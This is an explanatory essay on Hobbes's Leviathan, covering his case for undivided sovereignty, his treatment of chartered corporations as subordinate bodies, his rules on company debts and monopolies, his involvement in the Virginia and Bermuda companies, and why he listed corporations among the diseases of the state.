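# Hobbes's warning against corporations as lesser commonwealths inside the state

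## States and corporations in Hobbes's England

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) was an English philosopher best known for *Leviathan* (1651), which argues that people can live in peace only under a single authority whose power has no legal limit. He wrote it in exile in Paris, during and just after the civil wars in which Parliament defeated and beheaded Charles I. Late in the book, in the chapter *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*, he lists the diseases that kill states from within. One of them is "the great number of Corporations", which he compares to worms in a man's entrails.

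Hobbes's warning takes up half a sentence. It depends on his argument for the state, his view of which powers a state can't do without, and a broader sense of the word "corporation" than today's. In 1651 the City of London was a corporation, and so was a company of merchants trading to Hamburg.

### From insecurity to a sovereign

Hobbes starts with people who have no government. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind, as Concerning Their Felicity, and Misery* he argues that they are roughly equal, in that nobody is strong enough to be safe alone. The weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger.

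People could promise to leave each other in peace, and Hobbes thinks that reason supplies good rules for this. These "laws of nature" come down to treating others as one would like to be treated. But the rules run against partiality, pride and revenge, and covenants (binding agreements) "without the Sword, are but Words", as he puts it in *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Common-Wealth*. Until some power makes it safe to keep the rules, everyone may lawfully rely on his own strength.

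Hobbes then rules out lesser remedies. A small band is not enough, because a few extra men would give its enemy a decisive advantage and so tempt the enemy to attack. He gives no minimum number, but says a group is large enough when its enemy's advantage is not so plain that it settles the war in advance. Size alone is not enough either, because a large crowd whose members each follow their own judgement will quarrel over how to use their strength, and a few people who agree can subdue them. Uniting for a single battle or war also fails, because the allies fall out once the common enemy has gone.

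Hobbes gives six answers to the objection that bees and ants live together without a ruler. He argues that people, unlike bees, compete for honour, and that many think themselves wiser than whoever governs and try to reform things in different directions. He also argues that human agreement is artificial, unlike the natural agreement of bees, so it needs something besides the agreement itself to make it last.

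What remains is for everyone to confer all their power on one man or one assembly. Each person covenants with every other to give up the right of governing himself to this man or assembly, on condition that the other does the same. The multitude so united is a *commonwealth*, Hobbes's word for a state. Whoever acts for it is the *sovereign*, and everyone else is a subject. (Conquest can produce a commonwealth too, when the losers submit in exchange for their lives.)

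The sovereign makes no promise in this arrangement. Hobbes explains why the sovereign could not make one in *Of the Rights of Soveraignes by Institution*, the eighteenth chapter of *Leviathan*. Before the covenant the multitude is not yet one person, so it can't be a party to a contract. If the sovereign had contracted with each of them separately, and some later accused him of a breach, there would be no judge above both sides to settle the dispute, and they would be back to fighting. Hobbes admits that a sovereign may behave wickedly, but the sovereign therefore can't forfeit his position by doing so.

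### What it means to authorise a representative

The covenant relies on an idea that Hobbes sets out just before it, in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. For Hobbes, a *person* is anyone whose words and actions count either as his own or as someone else's. When an attorney signs for a client, the attorney is the "actor" and the client is the "author", who owns the action. Authority is the right to act that the author gives the actor. If the attorney makes a bargain within his commission, he binds the client as if the client had made it. If he exceeds his commission, he doesn't bind the client, and anyone who deals with him without checking the limits of that commission does so at their own risk.

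A crowd becomes one person when every member gives this authority to the same representative. For Hobbes, the unity lies entirely in the representative: "Unity, cannot otherwise be understood in Multitude." On this view, even a group with a common purpose or a long history is not one person unless somebody acts for it.

Hobbes extends the point to things that cannot consent. An overseer can act for a bridge, and a master for a hospital. A bridge cannot authorise anyone, so the overseer's authority has to come from the bridge's owners or governors. Hobbes holds that ownership exists only under a state, so nobody can represent a bridge or a hospital before there is a state. Readers who believe that a college or a town exists independently of the law, which merely recognises it, will want to reject this conclusion.

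People can authorise a representative "without stint", in which case they own everything he does, or they can limit his authority and own only what the commission covers. The subjects of a commonwealth have authorised their sovereign without stint. The head of a town or a company has only limited authority, and the sovereign sets its bounds. *Of Systems Subject, Politicall, and Private* calls such a body a subordinate "system" for this reason.

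Hobbes holds that an assembly can be a representative, just as a single man can, and that the majority's voice counts as the voice of all. But he denies that three men or assemblies are a representative if each can veto the others. They will often be "mute", most dangerously in time of war.

### The powers a sovereign cannot give away

Hobbes draws twelve consequences from the covenant. The first five protect the sovereign's position: subjects may not replace him, claim that he has forfeited his power, hold out against the majority that chose him, accuse him of injustice or punish him. The other seven concern his powers. He decides which doctrines are safe to teach, who may address crowds and who examines books before publication. He makes the rules of property and hears and decides all disputes. He makes war and peace, including setting the size of the army and levying the money to pay for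 it. He chooses ministers, magistrates and officers, rewards and punishes, and grants titles and ranks.

After listing the sovereign's powers, Hobbes separates those the sovereign can transfer to someone else "and yet the Power to protect his Subject be retained" from those he can't transfer without losing that power.

| Power | What follows if the sovereign gives it away |
|---|---|
| Coining money | He can still protect his subjects |
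| Disposing of the estates and persons of infant heirs | He can still protect his subjects |
| Pre-emption in markets (the right to buy before others) | He can still protect his subjects |
| All other "Statute Praerogatives" | He can still protect his subjects |
| The militia | He keeps the courts in vain, because nobody executes the laws |
| Raising money | He keeps the militia in vain |
| The government of doctrines | Fear of spirits frightens people into rebellion |
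| Any other right in the chapter's list, the courts included | The rest have no effect in keeping peace and justice |

In the sorting passage, Hobbes mentions the courts only to say that they become useless if the sovereign gives up the militia. They belong with the powers a sovereign must keep because Hobbes has already listed them among the sovereign's rights, and he goes on to make the same claim about every right in that list. A page earlier, he also argues that if nobody decides disputes, the laws of property are useless and everyone goes back to protecting himself by private force, which is the condition people set up the state to escape.

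The powers that matter depend on each other. A verdict is useful only if someone will enforce it, and the enforcers expect pay, which comes from taxes. Control of doctrine matters too because, in Hobbes's view, actions proceed from opinions, and taxes and soldiers are little use against a population (soldiers included) that fears damnation more than the gallows. Coining money is less essential than collecting it, though it looks grander, because a ruler can pay his troops with coins that someone else strikes.

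Transferring a power is different from having someone else exercise it. Hobbes writes that whoever commands the army as general, the sovereign "is alwayes Generallissimo". A king can therefore leave every battle to hired commanders and remain fully sovereign, so long as they still answer to him. Hobbes adds that a grant of one of the essential rights is void unless the sovereign renounces sovereignty itself in plain terms. This follows from his premises, but it may be of little help to a king who has signed away his army, since Hobbes also holds that command of the militia by itself makes its holder sovereign. The king keeps his legal right to the army but still has to recover control of it.

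Hobbes's claim that each power is useless without all the others is close to common sense for the army, taxes and courts, but weaker for titles and ranks. Hobbes thinks that quarrels over honour breed factions and eventually war, but they would ruin a state much more slowly than an unpaid garrison would. A defender of mixed government could also reply that a king and a parliament can hold different powers and cooperate. Against this, Hobbes points to the war he had just lived through. He writes that the people would never have split into armies if most of England had not come to believe that these powers were divided between the King, the Lords and the Commons.

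Hobbes recognizes that subjects of such unlimited power might well be miserable, and he grants that human life always involves some inconvenience. But he thinks the worst a government commonly does to its people is barely noticeable compared with a civil war.

### What counted as a corporation in 1651

A corporation was a group that could own property, sue and act through officers as if it were one person, and that continued to exist as its members changed. *The State of the Company* (Hein Jessen, 2012) recounts that Roman law already let certain bodies have common property, a common treasury and an attorney "on the pattern of the state", but only with permission. In England permission normally meant a royal charter, and people who formed an association without one could be punished for unlawful assembly.

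Many of these bodies were not commercial in the modern sense. Boroughs were incorporated towns with a mayor, property and often their own courts. Guilds controlled who could enter a craft and how members practised it. Oxford and Cambridge governed their scholars. Stern, in *Corporate Responsibilities*, treats company, city and colony as forms of one institution, all of which the British state tried to control at the same time.

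Merchants had two kinds of company. A *regulated company*, such as the Merchant Adventurers, did no trading itself. It held a monopoly over some branch of trade, admitted only merchants and set the rules, and each member bought and sold with his own money at his own risk. In a *joint-stock company*, the members pooled their capital, and the company traded as one and shared out profits and losses. Anyone who could afford a share could apply, merchant or not. According to *Hobbes, Cavendish, and the Bermuda Company* (Bauer, 2024), the Russia and Levant companies began as joint-stock companies and became regulated ones, and the East India Company of 1600 started out somewhere in between.

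The overseas companies also held powers that seem odd for private bodies. Hein Jessen lists the rights to wage war and make peace with non-Christians, to make laws and judge by them, to build forts and, sometimes, to coin money. By Hobbes's classification, coining money was harmless but waging war was not. Yet critics at the time complained mostly about the companies' monopolies, and much less about their forts and soldiers.

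### Hobbes in the Virginia and Bermuda companies

Hobbes had first-hand experience of such companies. In the early 1620s he was secretary to William Cavendish, a young nobleman he had earlier tutored. Cavendish helped direct the Virginia Company, which ran the English colony there, and was governor of the Bermuda (or Somers Isles) Company, which had split off from it. On 19 June 1622 Cavendish transferred one of his Virginia shares to "Mr Hobbs". The auditors allowed the transfer, and the shareholders' assembly, known as a court, ratified it. A share cost £12 10s and gave its holder a right to fifty acres, though Bauer puts the cost of sending and supplying six colonists to work the land at about £115.

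Over the next two years, two factions fought for control of both companies. Cavendish supported Sir Edwin Sandys, who headed one faction and was a leading opponent of absolute monarchy in the House of Commons. In May 1623 the crown put Cavendish, Sandys and two others under house arrest, and the king forbade the Bermuda Company to hold elections until further notice. He also complained that the two companies had been meeting together "in a confused manner" when they were separate bodies with separate governors. In the summer of 1624 the crown dissolved the Virginia Company, but the Bermuda Company continued to operate.

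Noel Malcolm (1981), the historian who discovered the share transfer, thought in *Hobbes, Sandys, and the Virginia Company* that this left little mark on *Leviathan*. On his account, Hobbes was a client who attended when his patron needed him and sometimes drafted documents, and he kept his philosophy separate from questions of fact.

Bauer argues that the mark was much larger, starting with how much Hobbes did. Malcolm counted him at thirty-seven courts. Bauer calls this a minimum, since the clerks ended their attendance lists with phrases like "with diverse others" and left Hobbes off even on the day he became a shareholder. On 17 March 1623 the Bermuda Company appointed Hobbes and its deputy governor, John Ferrar, to look into a shareholder who had let his planter sell tobacco to anyone. Malcolm took this for the routine answering of colonists' complaints. Bauer points out that the company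 advanced settlers' costs and recovered the money through first claim on the crop, so free sales threatened its income. Bauer seems right about the stakes, but his further claim, that Hobbes got the job because he was already an expert on the problem, is an inference from dates and attendance lists, as Bauer more or less admits.

The textual evidence is stronger. In *Leviathan* Hobbes maintains that incorporating a company of merchants grants it "a double monopoly", over buying and over selling. In the 1620s people still disagreed about what counted as a monopoly. Edward Misselden, who sided with the City merchants, applied the word to joint-stock companies but not to regulated ones. Sandys and Cavendish attacked the regulated companies for shutting people out. Hobbes's target, thirty years later, is also the regulated company, whose members have no common stock. He also holds that every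 investor in such a company should be able to attend its deliberations. Cavendish had similarly told the privy council in April 1623 that nobody would have risked his fortune in the venture without a vote in running it.

These parallels make it hard to believe that Hobbes forgot what he had seen. But they bear much more on his view of merchant companies than on his argument for the state, which does not depend on knowledge of the tobacco trade. Hein Jessen goes further, asking whether the joint-stock company, a legal person distinct from its owners and directors, helped Hobbes to think of the state as a person distinct from rulers and ruled, but he concedes that no direct causal link exists. The chronology is also awkward for the larger claim. As Bauer himself notes, Hobbes did not discuss monopolies in either of his earlier political treatises, *The Elements of Law* and *De Cive*. If the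 companies taught him something about politics in the 1620s, he did not publish that part of it until 1651.

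## How Hobbes bounds a corporation by its charter

Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) includes rules for keeping corporations under control, which fill most of chapter 22, "Of Systems Subject, Political, and Private." The chapter is much calmer in tone than the passage about worms. Hobbes compares lawful groups to the muscles of a body and spends pages on practical matters such as who has to pay a company's debts.

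### Sorting the groups inside a state

Hobbes calls any number of people joined in one interest or one business a *system*. A system is *regular* if one man or one assembly acts for all of them, and *irregular* if nobody does, as with a crowd at a market.

A regular system is independent if its representative answers to nobody, which is true only of a commonwealth. All the others are subordinate to some sovereign. A subordinate system is *political* if the sovereign's authority created it. Hobbes also calls such a system a body politic, or a person in law. A subordinate system is *private* if subjects set it up among themselves or a foreigner authorised it. A foreign king's commission has no public standing in England, even if he is sovereign at home. Private systems are lawful if the commonwealth allows them and unlawful otherwise.

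| Group | Who acts for it | Who set it up | Where Hobbes's scheme puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | A mayor or a council | The sovereign, by charter | Regular, subordinate, political |
| Trading company | An assembly of its members | The sovereign, by charter | Regular, subordinate, political |
| Family | The father or master | No charter, only the ordinary law | Regular, subordinate, private, lawful |
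| Gang of thieves | Its chief | Its members, with no public authority | Regular, subordinate, private, unlawful |
| Religious order directed from abroad | Its superior | A foreign authority | Regular, subordinate, private, unlawful |
| Crowd at a market | Nobody | Nobody | Irregular, lawful |

The family needs no charter because it is older than the state. Hobbes says that fathers were absolute sovereigns in their households before there was a commonwealth, and that afterwards they lose only the authority the law takes from them.

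Hobbes condemns the foreign-directed order because it both spreads doctrines and builds a party against the state. A Jesuit mission in England would fit this description, though he names no order.

The thieves are subordinate because they are still subjects, whether or not they accept it. Hobbes calls them a corporation because they have united under one representative to run their trade better, much as a guild does, though they lack permission.

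Hobbes is stricter with organised groups than with crowds. A crowd is lawful unless the state forbids it, its members intend harm, or it is large and nobody knows its purpose, whereas a private group with a representative needs the state's permission. He does not say how explicit that permission must be, so it is unclear whether a charity that elected a treasurer without asking permission would be lawful.

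A corporation and a state therefore have the same structure. Hein Jessen stresses that Hobbes's commonwealth differs from the bodies inside it only in being absolute and independent, and that the sovereign has to decide which bodies may exist, for much the same reason that he has to decide who owns what. Hobbes had noticed the likeness by 1640, when *The Elements of Law* began circulating in manuscript. In a passage that Mansell (2025) quotes in *Who Speaks for the Corporation?* (*Business Ethics Quarterly*), Hobbes observed that charters declared a corporation to be one person in law, but that nobody had noticed the same was true of a commonwealth. If a corporation already has members, a representative and a single legal person, independence is about the only thing a sovereign can still withhold from it.

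### How the charter and the law set limits

For Hobbes, a representative with unlimited power is a sovereign. If a king let the people of a town appoint someone to act for them in everything, he would no longer govern that town. This is why the head of a corporation always has limited authority.

Some charters contained sweeping grants, such as the right to make war. Hobbes holds that no grant makes a body independent unless it plainly releases the members from their subjection. If the wording only seems to imply this, he attributes the implication to the sovereign's "error and misreckoning", so a company can't claim independence from a loose phrase in its charter. A sovereign can still give a town away deliberately if he says so clearly.

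A corporation's charter and the general law limit what its representative may do. A subordinate body needs a written charter because nobody could remember all the restrictions on its business, times and places, whereas a commonwealth needs none because only the unwritten law of nature limits its sovereign. The subordinate body's letters must be "patent", meaning open, so that people can read them, and must carry the sovereign's seal. Hobbes thinks the letters will always leave gaps, where the ordinary law that binds every subject determines what the representative may do.

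Suppose a charter lets a mayor run a market, and he starts charging a toll on the king's highway. He acts for the whole town when he runs the market but only for himself when he charges the toll, so the offence is his alone.

If a council had voted for the toll, the act would belong to the council and to those who voted for it. Members who voted against it, or who stayed away without sending a proxy, would be innocent. The sovereign could dissolve the council or take away its letters, which Hobbes calls a capital punishment for an artificial body. The sovereign could also fine the common stock, provided that no innocent member owned part of it, but could not impose corporal punishment, since a corporation has no physical body.

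Hobbes advises members of a corporation who disagree with a decision to protest openly and have their dissent recorded. He says members of a sovereign assembly have no such liberty, because protesting there amounts to denying its sovereignty.

A member who thinks the corporation has wronged him takes his case to the sovereign's judges, because the corporation is only his fellow subject. Likewise, a company may sue a member who owes it money, but it may not seize his goods or imprison him on its own authority, since it would then be judging that the debt was due. A sovereign assembly does judge its own cause, because otherwise there would be no judge. The rule protects one of the powers that Hobbes thinks a sovereign cannot give away. It would presumably still let a borough court settle a quarrel between two bakers, if the charter provided for one.

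Hobbes applies all this to Virginia and the Somers Isles. Assemblies in London governed these colonies, and each sent out a single governor. Such an assembly has no power to seize a colonist's goods outside the colony, and must use the local courts like any other creditor. Hobbes says the same principles cover an assembly that governs a town, a university, a college or a church.

Hobbes also applies these rules to deputies whom a sovereign summons from towns and other parts of the country to advise on laws. He does not name Parliament, but English readers would have recognised it. These deputies are a body politic only while they meet, and they may discuss only what the sovereign puts to them. If they represented the people without limit, he argues, there would be two sovereigns over the same people. This put Parliament on the same legal footing as a company of merchants, two years after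 Parliament's side had beheaded the king. A parliamentarian could accept all these rules for subordinate bodies and still reply that Parliament was the sovereign, because the rules do not settle which body is supreme.

### Who pays for a loan and a fine

Hobbes has a general rule on debts for any body governed by an assembly, such as a college, and a special one for companies of merchants. For example, the assembly of a company of ten merchants might vote six to four to borrow £1,000 from an outsider. Later, the same six might outvote the same four to approve an act for which the company is fined £500.

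| What the company owes | Under the general rule for assemblies | Under the rule for merchants |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000 to an outsider | Each of the six owes the whole £1,000, and the other four owe nothing | Each of the ten owes the whole £1,000 |
| £500 as a fine | The six who voted for the act | Whoever voted for the act or helped to carry it out |
| £1,000 to one of its own members | Only the common stock pays | Only the common stock pays |

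When several people each owe the whole sum, the lender may pursue whichever is easiest to find, and once that person pays it, the debt is cleared for everyone. The six could afterwards agree to bear about £167 each, or the ten merchants £100 each, but Hobbes gives no rule for sharing the loss.

The general rule treats a vote to borrow as a promise to repay. Under the merchants' rule, liability doesn't depend on that promise, so a member who spoke and voted against the loan could still lose £1,000. Hobbes explains that an outsider can't be expected to know the company's private rules, and sees only ten men who all owe him money.

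This is hard to reconcile with his rule for a body represented by a single man. There too the lender knows nothing of the charter, but Hobbes concludes from this that only the man who took the loan has to repay it, from the common stock or else from his own estate. In the merchants' case, he uses the same ignorance to hold the members liable. He could have said that merchants deserve the harsher rule because each of them joined for his own profit and had a seat in the assembly. He makes both points elsewhere in the chapter but doesn't use them here.

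Hobbes returns to individual guilt when he assigns the fine. If the six split it equally, they pay about £83 each. A merchant who voted against the act but then captained the ship that carried it out is also liable. Members who neither voted for the act nor helped carry it out are not liable. Their only possible offence is belonging to the company, and that can't be their crime because the commonwealth created the company.

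A tax works differently again, because it punishes nobody. Each merchant pays in proportion to his investment, so one who put in a fifth of the money pays a fifth of the tax.

If the £1,000 came from one of the ten, and the common stock held £400, he would get £400 back and lose the rest. Hobbes argues that a member who voted for the loan also voted to repay it, and that one who voted against it, or was absent, approved it by lending the money. Either way, he is both borrower and lender. He knew what the company could pay and nobody forced him to lend, so Hobbes says he can blame only his own folly.

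None of the merchants Hobbes describes has limited liability, the modern rule that a shareholder can lose no more than he put in. Hein Jessen, however, describes the new joint-stock trading companies as limited-liability bodies. Either Hobbes ignored that feature, or he was thinking of the regulated companies, whose members traded separately.

### The double monopoly

Few merchants could fill a ship alone, Hobbes writes, but they didn't need a charter to share one. They could form a partnership and divide the profits, or each sell his own goods at his own price. He says that a partnership is not a body politic, because it has no common representative to hold the members to any law beyond the ordinary one. Merchants incorporate, he argues, because they want to be the only buyers and the only sellers.

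A company with the sole right to trade with Russia is an example of what Hobbes means by a double monopoly. It is the only exporter of English cloth to Russia, so it can pay English weavers less and charge Russians more. It is also the only importer of Russian furs, so it can pay Russian trappers less and charge English customers more.

Hobbes objects only to what the company does at home, where low prices for English work and high prices for foreign goods are both "ill for the people". He would keep the merchants united in foreign markets and let them compete in England. They would bid against each other for cloth and undercut each other on furs, while Russians still faced a single buyer and a single seller. He thinks such companies would be "very profitable for a commonwealth".

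Keeping one half of the monopoly without the other may not be easy. A single seller usually keeps its price high by selling less. If the company ships less cloth to Russia, it needs less from English weavers, however freely the members compete to buy it. And competition in London won't make furs cheap if the company has brought back only a few. Hobbes's remedy would have stopped merchants from agreeing on prices at home, but he doesn't discuss who would control the quantities.

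Bauer thinks Hobbes had a more balanced view of monopolies than commentators have generally recognised when they take him for an opponent of them. Hobbes lists monopolies among the diseases of a state, but in *Behemoth*, his later history of the civil war, he criticises the Long Parliament, which had gone to war with the king, for abolishing all of them and leaving the kingdom "without money". Bauer concludes that Hobbes distrusted both the abuse of monopolies and their absence. A monopoly gave the crown a simple way to control and tax a whole branch of trade. It also gave merchants a common authority, which they needed in the East Indies because no court could reach them there. Those who sailed there separately in the 1590s soon fell into price wars, and often attacked and captured each other's ships.

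If this is right, Hobbes's remedy follows from his wider theory. Merchants need a common power in distant markets where no sovereign keeps the peace between them, but not in London.

Bauer's other evidence is mixed. The passage in *Behemoth* concerns money for the kingdom, and someone who deplores the loss of that money can still believe that monopolies cheat weavers. Bauer also finds it unlikely that Hobbes would have shared a policy with the Levellers, the radicals who demanded an end to monopolies. This argument is weak because political opponents often dislike the same thing. The best support is Hobbes's remark that companies united only in foreign markets would be profitable, but Bauer's quotation stops just before it.

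Hobbes had also seen that people's views on monopolies could depend on who held them. In April 1621 a parliamentary subcommittee chaired by his patron Cavendish annulled Thomas Roe's monopoly on tobacco imports. The next year Cavendish and his allies began negotiating an equivalent privilege for the Virginia and Bermuda companies. They argued that their monopoly would exclude nobody, since anyone who wanted to trade in tobacco could buy shares. Bauer calls this argument debatable but not dishonest, which seems generous.

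### Voting inside a company

Each merchant risks his own money for his own gain, so Hobbes thinks the most suitable representative is an assembly of all the members, and he would open the company's accounts and meetings to every investor. Bauer calls this arrangement democracy and traces it to distrust, because no merchant would leave his money to rivals he couldn't watch. Hobbes recommends it only for people who can be present. He says those who can't prefer to trust one governor, just as a rich man who doesn't want to run his own estate picks one servant over a committee.

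The crown found such assemblies alarming. In April 1623 the Virginia Company had to answer a charge that it had set up a "democraticall and tumultuous" government in the colony. The historian Andrew Fitzmaurice has argued that such companies fostered democratic thought and let people discuss self-government at some distance from the dangers of national politics. According to Mansell, Fitzmaurice also holds that Hobbes objected to corporations for this reason.

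In the chapter on systems, Hobbes recommends that merchants govern themselves by vote, and he makes no such objection there. He seems to think the charter makes this safe, because members can argue and protest about the company's business while someone above them has the final say over everything else. The crown's worry still makes sense, since people used to voting on a company's tobacco trade may come to expect a vote on taxes.

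### Leagues, retinues and crowds

A charter restrains only a body that has one, so Hobbes has separate rules for people who gather strength without incorporating. He is suspicious of any league, meaning a group bound by mutual promises that nobody is empowered to enforce. States may make leagues because no higher power protects them, but subjects already have that protection, so a league among them is mostly unnecessary and looks like a conspiracy. Hobbes treats it as unlawful if its purpose is evil or unknown to the state, so people who combine in secret are at fault even if they intend no harm.

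Hobbes is more permissive about lobbying. He calls members of a sovereign assembly a faction if they meet privately to steer the rest. But he allows an outsider whose case is before the assembly to make as many friends there as he can, and even to pay them unless a law forbids it. His reason is that, people being as they are, justice sometimes costs money. Under this rule, rich companies might always have the most friends in the assembly, a problem Hobbes does not address.

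The rule on private retinues is stricter. If a landowner needs thirty servants for his estate and his lawful business, and keeps two hundred, Hobbes calls it "faction, and unlawful". The commonwealth protects the landowner, so he does not need private force. Hobbes says that families that carried on armed feuds either acted unjustly or had no commonwealth.

This rule restricts how much strength a private person may hold, even if he has never used it. It would be hard to enforce, since a lord who wanted two hundred men could always find more work for them. A corporation may do only what its charter and the law permit, but Hobbes sets no matching limit in this chapter on its size or wealth.

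Hobbes does consider size when he judges crowds. A thousand men may sign a petition to a magistrate, but if a thousand come to deliver it they are a tumult, because one or two would have been enough. He gives no fixed number. A crowd becomes unlawful when it is too big for the officers present to suppress and bring to justice, so the same crowd might be lawful in a well-policed city and unlawful in a village with one constable. Someone worried about powerful companies could apply the same test by asking whether the state's officers could still bring them to court.

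### Whether the state or the members authorise a corporation

Modern readers disagree about where a corporation gets its authority in Hobbes's scheme. According to *concession theory*, it exists and has its powers only because the state grants them. Others hold that its members authorise it, and the state only permits and limits it. For Hobbes, whoever authorises an act owns it, so the answer also determines who is responsible when a chartered company or a licensed AI developer does harm.

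In *Hobbes Meets the Modern Business Corporation* (2021), Claassen reads Hobbes as an unusual concession theorist. The usual theory, that states charter corporations for public purposes, looks out of date now that anyone can form a company. Claassen argues that Hobbes lets merchants pursue private profit within a public framework of authority, and that his attack on monopolies is compatible with the modern idea of market failure. As Mansell summarises the argument, the citizens authorise the sovereign and the sovereign authorises the company, so all the citizens own the company's actions. In *Leviathan on a Leash* (2020), Sean Fleming even calls Hobbes's corporations "extensions of the state".

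Mansell also counts Kubala's *Hobbes, ius gentium, and the corporation* (2023) as a concession reading of Hobbes, though its main subject is the state. Earlier defenders of resistance had treated the people as a corporation that made a contract with its ruler and could hold him to it. Hobbes incorporated the state instead, which left no such people to make the contract. This fits concession theory, but it doesn't show where a company of merchants gets its authority.

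Mansell thinks a corporation's representative gets his authority from its members. In *On the Citizen* (*De Cive*), Hobbes writes that several persons may unite as one with the commonwealth's permission, and in *Leviathan* merchants "bind themselves up in one corporation". Mansell argues that the charter limits the representative's power but is not the source of that power and does not determine who holds it. If the sovereign were the author of everything a company did, that would include decisions made for private profit, and Mansell thinks a sovereign has authority to act only for public purposes.

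The main evidence is Hobbes's statement that what a representative does within his letters is "the act of everyone". Claassen takes "everyone" to mean all the citizens. Mansell points out that the Latin edition of *Leviathan* adds "of those who compose the body", which favours the members. But Hobbes's reason is that whatever a representative does within the sovereign's letters is the sovereign's act, "and therefore every member of the body is author of it". The members own the act because, as subjects, they have authorised the sovereign. Mansell accepts this step, but it weakens his case because it would make every other subject an author too. On this passage the concession readers have the stronger case, even though the Latin wording mentions only the members.

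Mansell's point about who chooses the representative holds for merchants but not for colonies or provinces, which are also bodies politic. There, the sovereign commissions a governor or an assembly, and the people governed need not have a say.

The rules on debt support Mansell more. If a company's acts were the state's acts in every sense, one would expect the sovereign to be liable for its loans, but Hobbes never suggests that he is. Those who voted for the loan must repay it or, among merchants, all the members must. A concession reader could answer that owning an act is different from owing money, but Hobbes connects the two when he says that the author of a borrowing is obliged to repay it.

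Extending Hobbes's account of merchants to modern shareholders requires a further step. Mansell maintains that Hobbes was describing joint-stock companies, the closest forerunners of the modern corporation. Bauer and Claassen think he meant regulated companies. Hobbes's text favours their reading, since it says the merchants have no common stock apart from what they contribute to buy, supply and man ships. Mansell's example of shareholder responsibility is the oil company BP, which put the cost of the Deepwater Horizon disaster at $61.6 billion between 2010 and 2016. Its shareholders bore that cost through the company without anyone having to show that they were to blame. Under Hobbes's rule for merchants, a creditor could have pursued any one shareholder for a whole debt.

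Families and thieves are hard to reconcile with the idea that all group authority comes from the state. A father's authority is older than the commonwealth and needs no grant. The thieves have no public authority, yet Hobbes says that they unite themselves into one person with a representative. So people can form a corporation without a concession, though it will be unlawful. Hobbes still does not treat groups as real persons whom the law merely recognises, since for him a group's unity always lies in whoever acts for it. But because people can form a corporation without the state, a sovereign who cancels a charter may find the members still meeting, with the same leader and money, and will then have to break them up by force.

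## Why Hobbes listed corporations among the diseases of the state

Hobbes includes corporations in chapter 29 of *Leviathan*, where he goes through everything he thinks can ruin a state from within. He does so even though a sovereign who can cancel a corporation's charter and send soldiers to break up its meeting would seem to have little to fear from it.

Hobbes argues that nothing mortals make can be immortal, but that a well-made state need never die of an internal disease. When one does, he blames people as the state's "makers", not as its "matter". They get tired of fighting and want to unite in a lasting state, but they don't know how to make suitable laws and lack the humility to let anyone reduce their own greatness. They end up with a "crazy building" that barely lasts their lifetimes.

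### Where corporations come in the list

Hobbes begins with defects in how a state is founded. A man who wants a crown sometimes accepts less power than peace and defence require, often hoping to take the rest back later. When he tries, the attempt looks unjust, and foreign states are glad to help whoever resists him. For example, William the Conqueror swore not to infringe the liberty of the Church, and a century later the Pope backed Archbishop Thomas Becket against Henry II.

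Hobbes next lists six seditious doctrines, including that every private man may judge good and evil for himself, that the sovereign is subject to his own laws, and that sovereign power may be divided. He then turns to rival sovereigns. After that, he writes that the diseases he has named so far are those "of the greatest and most present danger", and that there are others "not so great", among which he includes corporations.

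| Part of the chapter | What goes wrong | Hobbes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Defects of founding | A ruler accepts too little power | Children of diseased parents, who break out in boils and scabs |
| Seditious doctrines | People judge the law by their own consciences | Poison |
| Seditious doctrines | Subjects of a king read Greek and Roman praise of killing tyrants | The bite of a mad dog |
| Rival sovereigns | A clergy claims to make laws of its own | Epilepsy |
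| Rival sovereigns | A king and two assemblies share the sovereign's powers | A man with another man growing out of his side |
| "Not so great" | The treasury can't raise money for a war | Ague (a shivering fever) |
| "Not so great" | Monopolies and tax contracts make a few men too rich | Pleurisy |
| "Not so great" | People follow a popular man instead of the law | Witchcraft |
| "Not so great" | A town can raise and pay a great army | None of its own |
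| "Not so great" | There are a great number of corporations | Worms in the entrails |
| "Not so great" | Amateurs dispute against absolute power | Smaller worms, called ascarides |
| "Not so great" | The state keeps trying to conquer more | Bulimia, wounds and wens (cysts) |
| "Not so great" | People live idly and spend wastefully | Lethargy and consumption |

The order is only a rough guide to how dangerous Hobbes thought each disease was, since he says the patient may die of the ague and calls the popular man's conduct "plain rebellion". But he writes a long paragraph about the rival clergy and half a sentence about corporations, so he evidently thought divided sovereignty was a much more urgent problem.

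### What the worms do

Hobbes explains how most of these diseases cause harm. In an ague, something obstructs the veins, the limbs go cold and tremble, and the heart finally forces the blood through or the patient dies. Similarly, when subjects won't pay, the sovereign delays as long as he can, then uses legal stratagems to get small sums, and at last must take the money by force or perish.

Hobbes does not explain how corporations harm the state. He writes only that they are like "many lesser commonwealths in the bowels of a greater", and compares them to "worms in the entrails of a natural man". Readers have to infer the harm, mostly from the words "lesser commonwealths".

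If the townspeople of a borough wanted to resist the king, they would already have a mayor to lead them, a council and court with agreed rules, and a chest of market tolls to draw on. People in Hobbes's state of nature have to create all of this from nothing, while distrusting each other, whereas the borough lacks only independence. Hein Jessen quotes the political theorist David Runciman, who points out that calling corporations lesser commonwealths makes sense only if a commonwealth is itself a greater corporation.

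This explains why a corporation could become a rival state, but Hobbes complains about how many there are. His heading for the passage in Part II of *Leviathan* includes the words "Multitude Of Corporations". He doesn't say why the number matters, though his other arguments suggest some reasons.

One reason Hobbes compared corporations to worms in the body is money. Worms live on what their host has eaten, and every corporation keeps back some money in tolls, fees and common stock. Elsewhere in *Leviathan* Hobbes compares money to blood, which has to circulate through the whole body, and in the passage on the ague he worries about money that never reaches the treasury. The funds held by two hundred towns might affect the pay of an army, though one town's would not.

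Another reason concerns obedience. Hobbes calls punishments and rewards the nerves of a commonwealth, because the sovereign uses them to move his subjects. He says this when discussing the clergy, who can threaten people with punishments far worse than a fine. But a guild has small punishments and rewards too, since it can fine a craftsman or shut him out of his trade. The more guilds and boroughs there are, the more people's everyday hopes and fears depend on someone other than the sovereign.

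Charters may also be hard to take back. The first disease Hobbes lists is a ruler's giving up power and then looking unjust when he tries to recover it, and a king who cancelled a charter could face the same accusation. The more charters he had granted, the more people would wonder whether theirs was next. Hobbes doesn't apply the argument to charters, and he would say that the king had every right to cancel them. But he thought that the appearance of injustice in such cases had helped to cause rebellions.

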